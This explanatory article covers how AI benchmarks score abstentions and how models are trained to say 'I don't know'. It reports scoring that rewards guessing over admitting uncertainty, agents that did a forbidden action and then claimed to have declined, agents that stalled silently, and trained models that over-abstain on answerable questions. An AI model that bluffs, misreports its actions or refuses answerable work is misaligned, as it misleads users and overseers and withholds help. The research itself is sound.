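| Overall accuracy | 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort |
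| Hallucination rate | 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon |

A model that always abstained would now have a much lower net score than the leader. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%.

Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions and partly correct answers, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or roughly 57%. By this measure the best model on the test looks far less trustworthy than LFM3-1.7B, even though it answers only about one question in eight incorrectly.

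The hallucination rate ignores correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it doesn't get right. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong therefore has a rate of 100%, while a model that gets one wrong and abstains on 99 has a rate of 1%. The more accurate the model, the fewer questions the rate is based on.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), although it gives no new wrong answers.

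This has a small practical effect. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives 10% of the weight to overall accuracy on this test and another 5% to 100% minus the hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under these weights, the test's contribution to the model's score falls from 10.04 points to 10.00 when the model answers one more question correctly. A system that always abstained would get the full 5 points for the second component and none for the first.

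### When "no answer" is the right label

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so an abstention there never counts as correct. In other datasets, "no answer" is the right label for some questions, and abstaining on them is correct. Overall accuracy on those datasets therefore combines two different skills, answering correctly and abstaining when there is no answer.

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018, made this problem familiar. In its official test set, 48.9% of the questions had no answer in the passage, so a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%. A strong system of the time scored about 66%, with partial credit for overlapping words, which was only 17 points better than never answering. Modern systems long ago passed these scores. It is still worth reporting results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as the official scoring program did.

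A single average hides more than the baseline. Two invented systems show how much depends on the mix of questions:

| System | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions | Average if half are unanswerable | Average if a tenth are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Cautious | 50% | 90% | 70% | 54% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

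The eager and cautious systems tie at 70% on the test, where half the questions are unanswerable. If only a tenth of real users' questions are unanswerable, the eager system is 32 points better. Test designers choose the proportion for convenience, often half and half, and there's no reason for real questions to match it. Someone who has each system's separate scores on answerable and unanswerable questions can recompute its average for any mix, which is impossible from the 70% alone.

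Unanswerable questions can also test for social prejudice. Kalai and colleagues cite the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which the answer marked correct is often a form of "I don't know". One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. A system that always abstains would get all such questions right and appear free of prejudice. To test whether a model recognises missing evidence, the designer must also include questions that provide the evidence.

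*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into every item. It tests agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version has a single change that makes acting a mistake, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score 50% if the two versions were averaged, but it scores 0% on pairs. An agent that ignores the content and decides at random can't exceed 25%.

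The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. But Gemini was correct on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus was correct on 76.5% and 79.0%. Scoring by pairs removes the reward for always attempting or always declining, but readers still need the two separate scores to see which of the two errors a model makes more often.

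### What counts as an abstention

All these measures require sorting the replies into correct, wrong and abstained. Many replies don't fit neatly into one category, and the rule for sorting them can change a model's score by more than the difference in score between competing models.

Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took none of the forbidden actions but never explained that there was a problem. It either stopped or delivered part of the work without comment. They count this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. One could also argue that it is a success, since no harm was done.

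Liu and colleagues therefore rescored the results with full credit for silent stalls. Kimi K2.5, which stalled silently in 37.6% of these runs, rose 24.1 points, from 33.5% to 57.6% of pairs correct. Opus 4.7 rarely stalled, so it gained only 5.0 points and fell from second place to fifth. With half credit, the ranking stayed close to the original. The scoring rule thus matters most for models that often stall silently.

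In the reverse case, which is rarer but worse, the agent carried out the forbidden action and then told the user that it had declined, or raised the problem only afterwards. This happened in 2.6% of the runs. A grader who read only the final message would count it as an abstention. Liu and colleagues also checked the action log and found 98 of the 115 cases that way. The other 17 were tasks that asked only for a report, so the log contained no forbidden action.

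Some runs produced no usable reply, usually because the agent ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues leave these runs out of the totals, much as accuracy when answering leaves out abstentions. Counting them as failures barely changes the overall ranking, but it swaps the top two, giving Opus 58.2% and Gemini 57.4%. Gemini had led by only a tenth of a point, which was a statistical tie.

AA-Omniscience, a question-answering test, has a category for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton, and Jackson and colleagues treat "25" as partly correct. Under their formula, a partly correct answer leaves the net score unchanged, as "I don't know" does. A model that is unsure of the decimal place can therefore round its answer and avoid the penalty for a wrong one. Counting partly correct answers as wrong would lower the net score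 by one point for every 1% of replies that are partly correct, and counting them as correct would raise it by the same amount.

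## When does a scoring rule make guessing pay?

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The size of this penalty determines exactly how sure a learner should be before it answers, if the goal is the highest average score.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the learner's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

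p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. If p equals t, answering and abstaining are worth the same on average.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score if 40% likely to be right | If 85% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
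| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −5.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The learner that put 40% on "autumn" for Anna Weber should give that answer under only the first of these four rules. It put 85% on "winter" for her neighbour, and should give that answer under the first three.

A designer who wants answers only above some threshold t can work backwards and set L = t/(1 − t). (In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give 2 as the penalty for t = 0.75, but this is a slip, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.)

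This rule is a version of one that Chow (1970) worked out for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as having one loss for a wrong label and another for rejecting the input, with the best strategy being to reject whenever labelling has the higher expected loss. Here, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less. The learner should therefore abstain when (1 − p)(1 + L) is greater than 1, which gives the same threshold.

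Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it abstains at each threshold. Suppose raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a learner abstain on ten more questions. It gave each of those answers a 50 to 60% chance of being right, so if its probabilities are accurate, four or five of the ten would have been wrong. Likewise, near a threshold of 0.75, the learner gives up about three right answers for each wrong one it avoids. At L = 3, the points it loses by abstaining on those questions equal the penalty it avoids.

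All this depends on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If L = 3 and a learner is right 60% of the time when it reports 80%, the reported probability implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, but the learner actually loses 0.6. The reasoning also assumes that the goal is to maximize the average score, whereas a student who is two points short of a pass may do better to guess.

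The grading also has to be correct. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions overall and 57% of those on virology. If each error meant that the true answer got no credit, a learner that answered every virology question correctly would get credit for only 43% of them. At L = 1, it would score higher by abstaining on all of them, unless it could identify the faulty ones.

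### When abstaining scores the same as an error

With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right is enough. Kalai and colleagues state this formally as their Observation 1. Suppose the grader gives every response either 0 or 1, gives 0 to every abstention, and gives 1 to at least one response. Then, whatever the test-taker believes about which responses will earn the 1, abstaining is never the best reply. The proof is short:

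1. Some response earns 1. Abstentions earn 0, so that response must be a substantive answer.
2. There are only finitely many plausible answers. If each had no chance at all of earning the 1, there would be no chance that any of them did, which contradicts step 1. At least one answer therefore has some chance.
3. The average score for an answer is its chance of earning the 1. The answer from step 2 is worth more than 0, and abstaining is worth exactly 0.

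The probabilities of the 365 possible birthdays add up to 1, so the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/365, even for someone who knows nothing.

This example also shows that the gain from guessing can be small. Blind guessing adds about 25 points per 100 questions on a test with four options, but only about 0.3 on a test of strangers' birthdays. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that the case for guessing is stronger for multiple choice, where a random guess beats abstaining regardless of the model's knowledge, than for open questions. Observation 1 assumes that answering has no drawback, and on an open question even a slight one could make abstaining better.

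The other assumptions can also fail. For example, abstaining earns the point on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The observation also doesn't show that a model has to bluff, since "Probably autumn, but this is a guess" would earn the same point as "autumn" if the grader accepted hedged answers.

A scoring rule that rewards guessing can affect a language model even if the model isn't trying to score points. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data, designs and methods partly by benchmark results, so they end up favouring models that guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a more direct effect, which occurs when a benchmark supplies the reward during training. With GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a response without the right number earns nothing, so declining to answer never earns a reward.

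### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common this kind of grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each use a single test of their own.

| What earns credit | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
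|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right option or matching the reference answer | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Passing a program's checks | IFEval (following instructions), SWE-bench (repairing software) | None |
| A high rating from a model, on a scale of 1 to 10 | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use a model to compare answers with the reference, and whenever that model accepts a wrong answer, it slightly raises the average score for guessing.

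The incentive to guess is greatest where models fail most. When Kalai and colleagues did the review, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30%. Each model therefore earned no credit on more than 70% of the questions, and on those a wrong answer scored no worse than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined a small sample of ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, a few of which accept "I don't know". But their argument is about the scores developers compete on, so prominent tests are the right ones to examine. Artificial Analysis has since started counting AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate in its overall ranking, but it gives more weight to the test's plain accuracy score, which still rewards guessing.

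A test's designers can't prevent this on their own. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it is unsure of. But Kalai and colleagues say that people often report plain accuracy as the main SimpleQA result. This is one reason they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

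### Penalties in human examinations

Examiners faced the same problem long before language models existed. Kalai and colleagues list exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE.

The traditional penalty makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. With m options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/m, so L must satisfy

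1/m − L(m − 1)/m = 0,

which gives L = 1/(m − 1). For four options the penalty is a third of a point. Putting this L into the formula for the threshold gives t = 1/m, exactly the chance of a blind guess being right.

This penalty never makes abstaining the better choice. A student's probabilities for the m options add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/m and always reaches the threshold. If the student has any reason to prefer one option, guessing raises the expected score. A student who can rule out one option of four has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly and gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a point on average, although the answer will be wrong two times out of three.

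The threshold is below the accuracy of blind guessing on some exams and above it on others. NEET has given four marks for a right answer and taken one away for a wrong one, with four options per question. That makes L = 1/4 and t = 20%, so even a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. The AMC 12 has given 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, with five options. A blank earns a quarter of full credit, so the threshold is 25%. A student who can rule out one option breaks even on average by guessing, and a student who can rule out two comes out ahead.

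A "don't know" option also makes scores depend on how willing people are to guess. This matters a lot in medical progress tests, where students from every year may sit the same graduate-level paper, so beginners can't answer much of it. Suppose two students each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and can rule out one option on each of the other 40. On those 40, one always guesses and the other abstains whenever allowed to.

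| Rule | Average score of the student who guesses | Score of the student who abstains |
|---|---|---|
| May abstain, no penalty | 73 | 60 |
| May abstain, penalty of 1/3 | 64 | 60 |
| Must answer, no penalty | 73 | 73 on average |

The penalty reduces the guesser's advantage from 13 points to 4. A penalty of 1/2 would remove it here, but students who could rule out two options would still gain by guessing. Requiring an answer gives both students the same expected score of 73 but adds luck to their results. Each would typically score about 3 points above or below 73, whereas the student who abstains gets 60 every time. An examiner therefore has to choose between random error from guessing and a systematic advantage for people who are willing to guess.

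### Putting the rule in the question

Students usually know how an exam penalises errors, but a language model's prompt usually omits the penalty because researchers apply it only when they calculate the scores. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless under that rule.

The rule is mostly worded as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. In the prompt for t = 0.75, the model is told to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and that abstaining earns 75% credit. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t) is the penalty for an error. Rewarding abstentions and penalizing errors therefore give the same threshold for answering.

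Models may not treat a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors alike. A small trial by Kalai and colleagues suggested that models perform similarly with either wording. But *I-CALM* (2026) found them much more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty, according to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

Some testers already tell models that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, includes the instruction "This is a guessing game, not a test." Under that rule, a model's caution has less effect on its accuracy. An instruction never to abstain had a similar effect, reversing the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

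### The two-sample experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces false answers. The method was simple:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

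A February 2026 experiment tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A copy of the code notes, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers without the check.

The models first received the questions with no scoring rule, and the same responses were scored both ways. The last two columns of this table are derived from the published scores.

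| Model, no rule stated | Accuracy, without → with check | Net score, without → with check | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 19 points | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 30 points | 7 points |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 32 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 10 points | 3 points |

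The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer judged on accuracy would reject it, but a small penalty for wrong answers would reverse that decision. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones removed, so the check would raise its score at any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer. The threshold is lower for the other three models.

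Next, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. The table gives the scores as Moon quotes them, with and without the check for penalties of 0 and 1, and only without it for 3 and 9.

| Model, rule stated | L = 0, without → with check | L = 1, without → with check | L = 3, without check | L = 9, without check |
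|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the scoring rule raised scores even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, where the prompt told models to always answer, Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.37 to 0.46. With no rule, it had abstained on about a third of the questions, and it evidently knew or could guess some of those answers.

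The result at L = 0 is weaker evidence than it looks. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so at that setting the model picked the better of its two answers instead of returning "I don't know". The fall in accuracy with no rule stated and the small rise with the zero-penalty rule therefore come from different procedures. A developer who knew that only accuracy counted could have picked the better answer without an open rubric. The benefit of stating the rule is that a single system can switch between the procedures depending on the penalty in the prompt.

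The check also takes more work, since each question needs two answers and a judgement. Kalai and colleagues didn't adjust for this extra work, and they describe the experiment as stylised.

At the two higher penalties, all four unaided models scored below zero, so a system that always abstained would have beaten them. At L = 9, the models were prompted to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, but their scores show they were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, −1.01, which means at most 80% of its answers were right. For Gemini 3 Pro, the limit is 75%. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

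Newer models answer more questions correctly, but a penalty of 9 is still severe. Claude Fable 5.2's answers on AA-Omniscience (79% right, about 12% wrong) would score 0.43 at L = 3 and −0.29 at L = 9, although Fable might abstain more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty.

### Objections to stated penalties

Some errors do more harm than others, so no single L suits every case. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They argue that a test's penalty doesn't need to match the actual harm. In their view, setting a penalty for each use and each group of users would be impractical, and developers would never agree on one hidden penalty for everything. If the prompt states the threshold, the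 grading is objective even when the threshold is arbitrary or random, and one model can be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher at some values and a bolder one at others.

That works well for comparing models, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use in a real product. Someone still has to decide how many right answers are worth losing to avoid one wrong one.

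Another objection is that correct, wrong and abstained are crude categories. "Sometime in autumn" may be true and useful when "30 September" would be a guess, and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say they kept the scheme simple on purpose. Adding abstention to correct and wrong at least leaves room for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also doubt that numerical confidence estimates would always be better, since few people want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

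Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because Observation 1 applies to any system. When a search finds nothing, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess, and some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will stay unanswerable.

The most serious objection to tests that state their scoring rule is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well on such tests and still guess freely in conversation. With no rule stated, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions and got 28% wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and suggest that these tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how bad an error would be. The scores would have to suit each context, however, and assessing the different harms would be hard.

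A stated rule is also useful only if models follow it. In November 2026, Moon reported that small open models abstained far more when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, but hardly changed their behavior when the threshold changed. A model that abstains more under an open rubric may therefore be reacting to the prompt's wording. Moon recommends that anyone using stated rules report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

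## How is a learner trained to say "I don't know", and what does that cost in accuracy?

A penalty in the prompt works only if the learner adjusts its answers to it. Changing the loss, labels or reward used in training can change how readily the learner abstains. Overall accuracy then tends to fall, because the learner either attempts fewer questions or gets worse at answering them.

### An extra class with a fixed price

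A classifier for K ordinary answers has K outputs, each a score for one answer, and picks the highest. To let it abstain, the designer adds an output for "?" and sets a price α for choosing it. The loss on one example is then

- 0 for the right answer,
- 1 for a wrong answer,
- α for "?".

*Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) calls this the abstain(α) loss. Under Chow's rule, the learner should answer when the probability p that its best answer is right is greater than 1 − α. If L is the penalty for an error, then α = 1/(1 + L), so an α of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of 9.

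Neural networks can't learn from this loss directly. Training adjusts the outputs in small steps to lower the loss, but a small step usually doesn't change the chosen answer, so the loss stays the same. Designers therefore train on a smoother substitute. Theorists call a substitute consistent if the learner that minimises it, given unlimited data and enough flexibility, follows Chow's rule and abstains exactly when p is below 1 − α.

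One substitute that works converts the K + 1 scores into positive shares s that add up to 1, and charges

−log s(y) − (1 − α) log s(?)

on an example with label y. The average loss is lowest when each answer's share is proportional to its true probability and the share of "?" is proportional to 1 − α. "?" therefore has the largest share exactly when 1 − α exceeds the probability of every answer. Anna Weber's seasons had probabilities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.15. With α = 0.5, the ideal shares are 0.13, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.10, with 0.33 for "?", so the learner abstains. With α = 0.7, "?" gets 0.23 and autumn 0.31, so it answers. Without the second term the share of "?" would shrink to nothing, because no label is ever "?".

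Some plausible substitutes lack this property. *Consistent Algorithms* shows that two standard versions of the hinge loss, the one behind support vector machines, lead to Chow's rule at α = 0.5. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) studies a system with a separate rejector instead of an extra output. A natural extension of a known two-class method to many classes rules out the exponential loss, but the hinge loss still works. With an unsuitable substitute, a designer could therefore set the right penalty for abstaining, collect unlimited data and still get a learner that abstains on the wrong questions.

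### Labels from the learner's own mistakes

A language model can produce any text, so it has no fixed list of K answers to extend. The simplest approach is to write "I don't know" as the target for some training questions. In the 2018 experiments these labels came from an overseer that had reached no conclusion. *R-Tuning* (2023) took them from the learner's failures:

1. Ask the model each training question and compare its reply with the known answer.
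2. Keep the known answer as the target if the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" if the model was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new targets.

The number of attempts in step 1 implicitly sets a confidence threshold. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. With one attempt, the question would get a don't-know label 95% of the time. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that makes 256 attempts and uses the label only if all of them fail, which would happen to this question about twice in a million times.

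*R-Tuning* reported that models trained to say "I don't know" were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. Later tests confirmed this but also found that the trained models said "I don't know" far too often, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the R-Tuning method to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, then tested it on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and a multiple-choice science exam (ARC-Challenge). The last column here is derived from the paper's figures.

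| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| | After R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57% |
| BioASQ | Before | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 56% |
| | After R-Tuning | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 81% |
| ARC-Challenge | Before | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% | 82% |
| | After R-Tuning | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% | 84% |

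On the science exam, the model abstained on 88% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered hardly changed, so abstaining on the same share at random would have done almost as well.

One cause is conflicting labels. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that questions the model represents in similar ways can receive opposite labels, so the model learns to treat questions it knows as unknown. Such conflicts are likely when each label is based on a single attempt, since two questions that the model gets right half the time can easily receive different labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that the labels also go out of date, because they describe the model when it was tested, before fine-tuning changes what it can answer.

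### The [IDK] token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoided question sets altogether. They continued a model's original training, in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) of ordinary text, after adding a new token, [IDK], to its vocabulary. If the model's top prediction is right, the loss is the usual one plus −log(1 − p([IDK])), a charge for putting any probability on [IDK]. This guards against over-abstention. If the top prediction is wrong, a share u of the target moves from the right token to [IDK]:

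u = ½ × (1 − p(right token)/p(top token)).

Suppose the correct next token is "Sweden", but the model gives it a probability of 0.10 and gives "Denmark" 0.40. Then u is ½ × (1 − 0.10/0.40), or 0.375, so the training target is 62.5% "Sweden" and 37.5% [IDK].

[IDK] can become the model's most likely prediction even though the right token always keeps at least half of the target, because a model often can't distinguish between many similar sentences. If ten such sentences have ten different endings, each ending gets about 6% of the target on average, while [IDK] gets 37.5% every time.

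Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on several sets of factual questions, which they reworded as sentences to complete. The coverage figures here are calculated from their results on two of these sets.

| | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy before | 52.0% | 35.5% |
| Overall accuracy after | 52.0% | 20.5% |
| Coverage after | 72% | 26% |
| Accuracy when answering | 72.5% | 78.1% |

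On TriviaQA the model had no net loss of right answers. On PopQA it lost 15 points, or about two-fifths of its right answers, so Cohen and colleagues' description of the loss as small doesn't fit every test. More training on the same text without [IDK] left both scores almost unchanged, so the new objective caused the difference. The method also depends on model size. Overall accuracy collapsed in the two smallest models they tried, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

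Simpler methods sometimes did nearly as well. On TriviaQA, sampling several answers from the unmodified model and abstaining when they disagreed gave 52.5% accuracy overall and 68.5% on the questions the model answered.

### Three reward levels

Reinforcement learning needs no don't-know labels. The model writes its own responses, a grader gives them points, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the method of Wei and colleagues, each question goes through four steps:

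1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. A grader gives +1 to each right answer, 0 to each abstention and −1 to each wrong answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

When the reward has only two levels, one for right answers and one for everything else, wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of answers that contains no right one. With three levels, an abstention earns more than a wrong answer.

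If a group of G responses has T right and F wrong answers, its average score is (T − F)/G. An abstention scores above that average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the method implies a confidence threshold of 50%. Under this formula, a group with one right answer and two wrong ones encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe every group with a right answer as discouraging it.

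The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B when given retrieved documents to read. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 92% | 53% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 82% | 59% |
| Two reward levels | 60.3% | 39.5% | 100% | 60% |
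| Three reward levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 76% | 74% |

Training with three reward levels raised overall accuracy by 7.8 points over the untrained model. The model trained with two levels is a fairer baseline for measuring the accuracy lost, because it had the same practice at answering. Compared with that model, adding the third level reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. Without the documents, the reductions were 4.1 and 40.9 points.

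Zhang and colleagues applied this training method to three models and three question sets. On average, the starting model had wrongly answered 84% of the questions that the trained model left unanswered, so about one abstention in six replaced a correct answer.

Raising the penalty for errors makes right answers more expensive to protect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics with different values of L:

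| Error penalty L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising L from 0 to 1 reduced the share of right answers by one point and the share of wrong answers by five. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced right answers by about 25 more points and wrong answers by only 3.5 more. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

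### Collapse to always abstaining

Suppose a model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If it answers a question correctly 30% of the time, it earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by answering, so abstaining is better if the model will never improve. But if practice could raise its success rate to 60%, answering would earn an average of +0.2. The reward for abstaining is available immediately, though, and a model that has stopped answering gets no more practice.

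Gao and colleagues' results suggest how much practice can matter. Llama 3.1 8B began with 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong on Natural Questions, a score of −0.17 per question under the three-level rule. Training with two reward levels raised it to 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong, a score of +0.13. Training with three levels from the start lowered it to 34.9% right. With a small batch of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, so all the responses in a group received the same reward and learning stopped.

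*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining, r, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
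|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite mostly stopped answering once the threshold passed its average accuracy, while Qwen, whose accuracy was above every threshold in the table, kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

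A model can collapse into always abstaining even when it could have found a better policy. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. With L = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With L = 20, the model ended up always abstaining and so scored 0, while the model trained with L = 10 averaged 0.56 per puzzle under the same L = 20 scoring.

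### Why the collapse spreads to easy questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why training can get stuck. Let a be the model's probability of answering and m the average points that answering earns, so that the average reward is a × m. An internal score v controls a through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The effect on the reward of a small change in v is

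a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model rarely answers, it gets almost no training signal to answer more often, even on questions where answering would now bring more reward than abstaining. Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty's effect on the choice between answering and abstaining is multiplied by the same factor, so it also weakens as answers become rare.

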